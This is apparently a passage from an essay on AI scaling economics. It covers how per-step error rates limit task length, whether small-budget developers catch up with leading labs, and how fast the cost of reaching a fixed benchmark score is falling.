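| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can manage, but the gain looks small on a benchmark. Progress will therefore appear to be slowing on a test made of short questions, even when it isn't slowing on long tasks.

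This doesn't contradict Ord's arithmetic. In the formula, task length is proportional to one over the error rate, which is how the ImageNet study defined "performance". Doubling the length therefore means halving the error rate. If errors per step fell as slowly with computation as ImageNet errors did, that would still take 512 times the computation at an exponent of 9. Sinha and colleagues give a reason to care about each halving, and a better defence of that definition of performance than the study gave.

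METR's horizons have grown much faster with computing than an exponent of 9 would allow, possibly because errors per step fall faster than errors on ImageNet. The formula also leaves out whether a model notices its own mistakes, which matters a good deal in practice. An agent that tests its code and fixes the faults can finish a long task despite many bad steps. But an uncorrected mistake can cause errors in every step that follows, and then the formula overestimates how long a task the agent can finish.

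### Whether smaller developers catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson draw a more hopeful conclusion from steep exponents. They argue that if extra computation improves models less and less, the companies that spend the most benefit less from each increase in spending. "Meek" models, built or run on small budgets, would then perform nearly as well as the best ones, and control of AI would be less concentrated than the size of the budgets suggests.

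The gap in error between two models can shrink while the gap in the number of steps they can manage grows. Suppose that a large developer always has 100 times the computing of a small one, and that dividing removable error by k takes k^6.5 times the computing. If the small developer's error is set at 1.00, the large one's is 0.49. After both budgets have grown 10,000-fold, the errors are 0.24 and 0.12. The gap has shrunk from 0.51 to 0.12, but the large developer's error is still half the small one's. If these are errors per step, and the small developer's model can manage 100 steps at first, the two models go from about 100 and 200 steps to about 410 and 840. The large developer's lead in steps has roughly quadrupled.

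So the catching-up argument holds for jobs where a little more accuracy hardly matters, such as sorting customers' emails, but not for work that involves a long chain of steps. It also assumes that the large developer has no better methods than the small one.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. A one-year lag is now a wider gap in capability than it used to be, because the leading models are improving faster. On Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, they have advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

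### The falling cost of a given score

The cost of matching earlier AI performance has fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. It fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The yearly decline was 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

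The 725-fold fall in that example is much steeper than the average because prices drop fastest just after a new level is reached. They fall about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a certain quality until competitors offer it too. The detailed measurements in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), go back to 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

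Estimates of this kind vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found the cost of obtaining a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall. Another reader pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts and people checking the output, and expected the cost of a finished job to fall more slowly.

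Using 13 for *g*, the yearly gain from algorithms in the demand formula, would be a mistake because 13 describes the price of running a model, whereas *g* describes the computation needed to train one. The figure also reflects cheaper chips, which the formula already counts in *h*, and changes in profit margins, which involve no computation.

Demand for computing can rise even as results already achieved get cheaper. While the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year, OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills rose three- and fourfold. Their customers were buying far more answers and setting harder tasks. A forecast based on a fixed target score would have predicted the price fairly well but none of the growth in spending.
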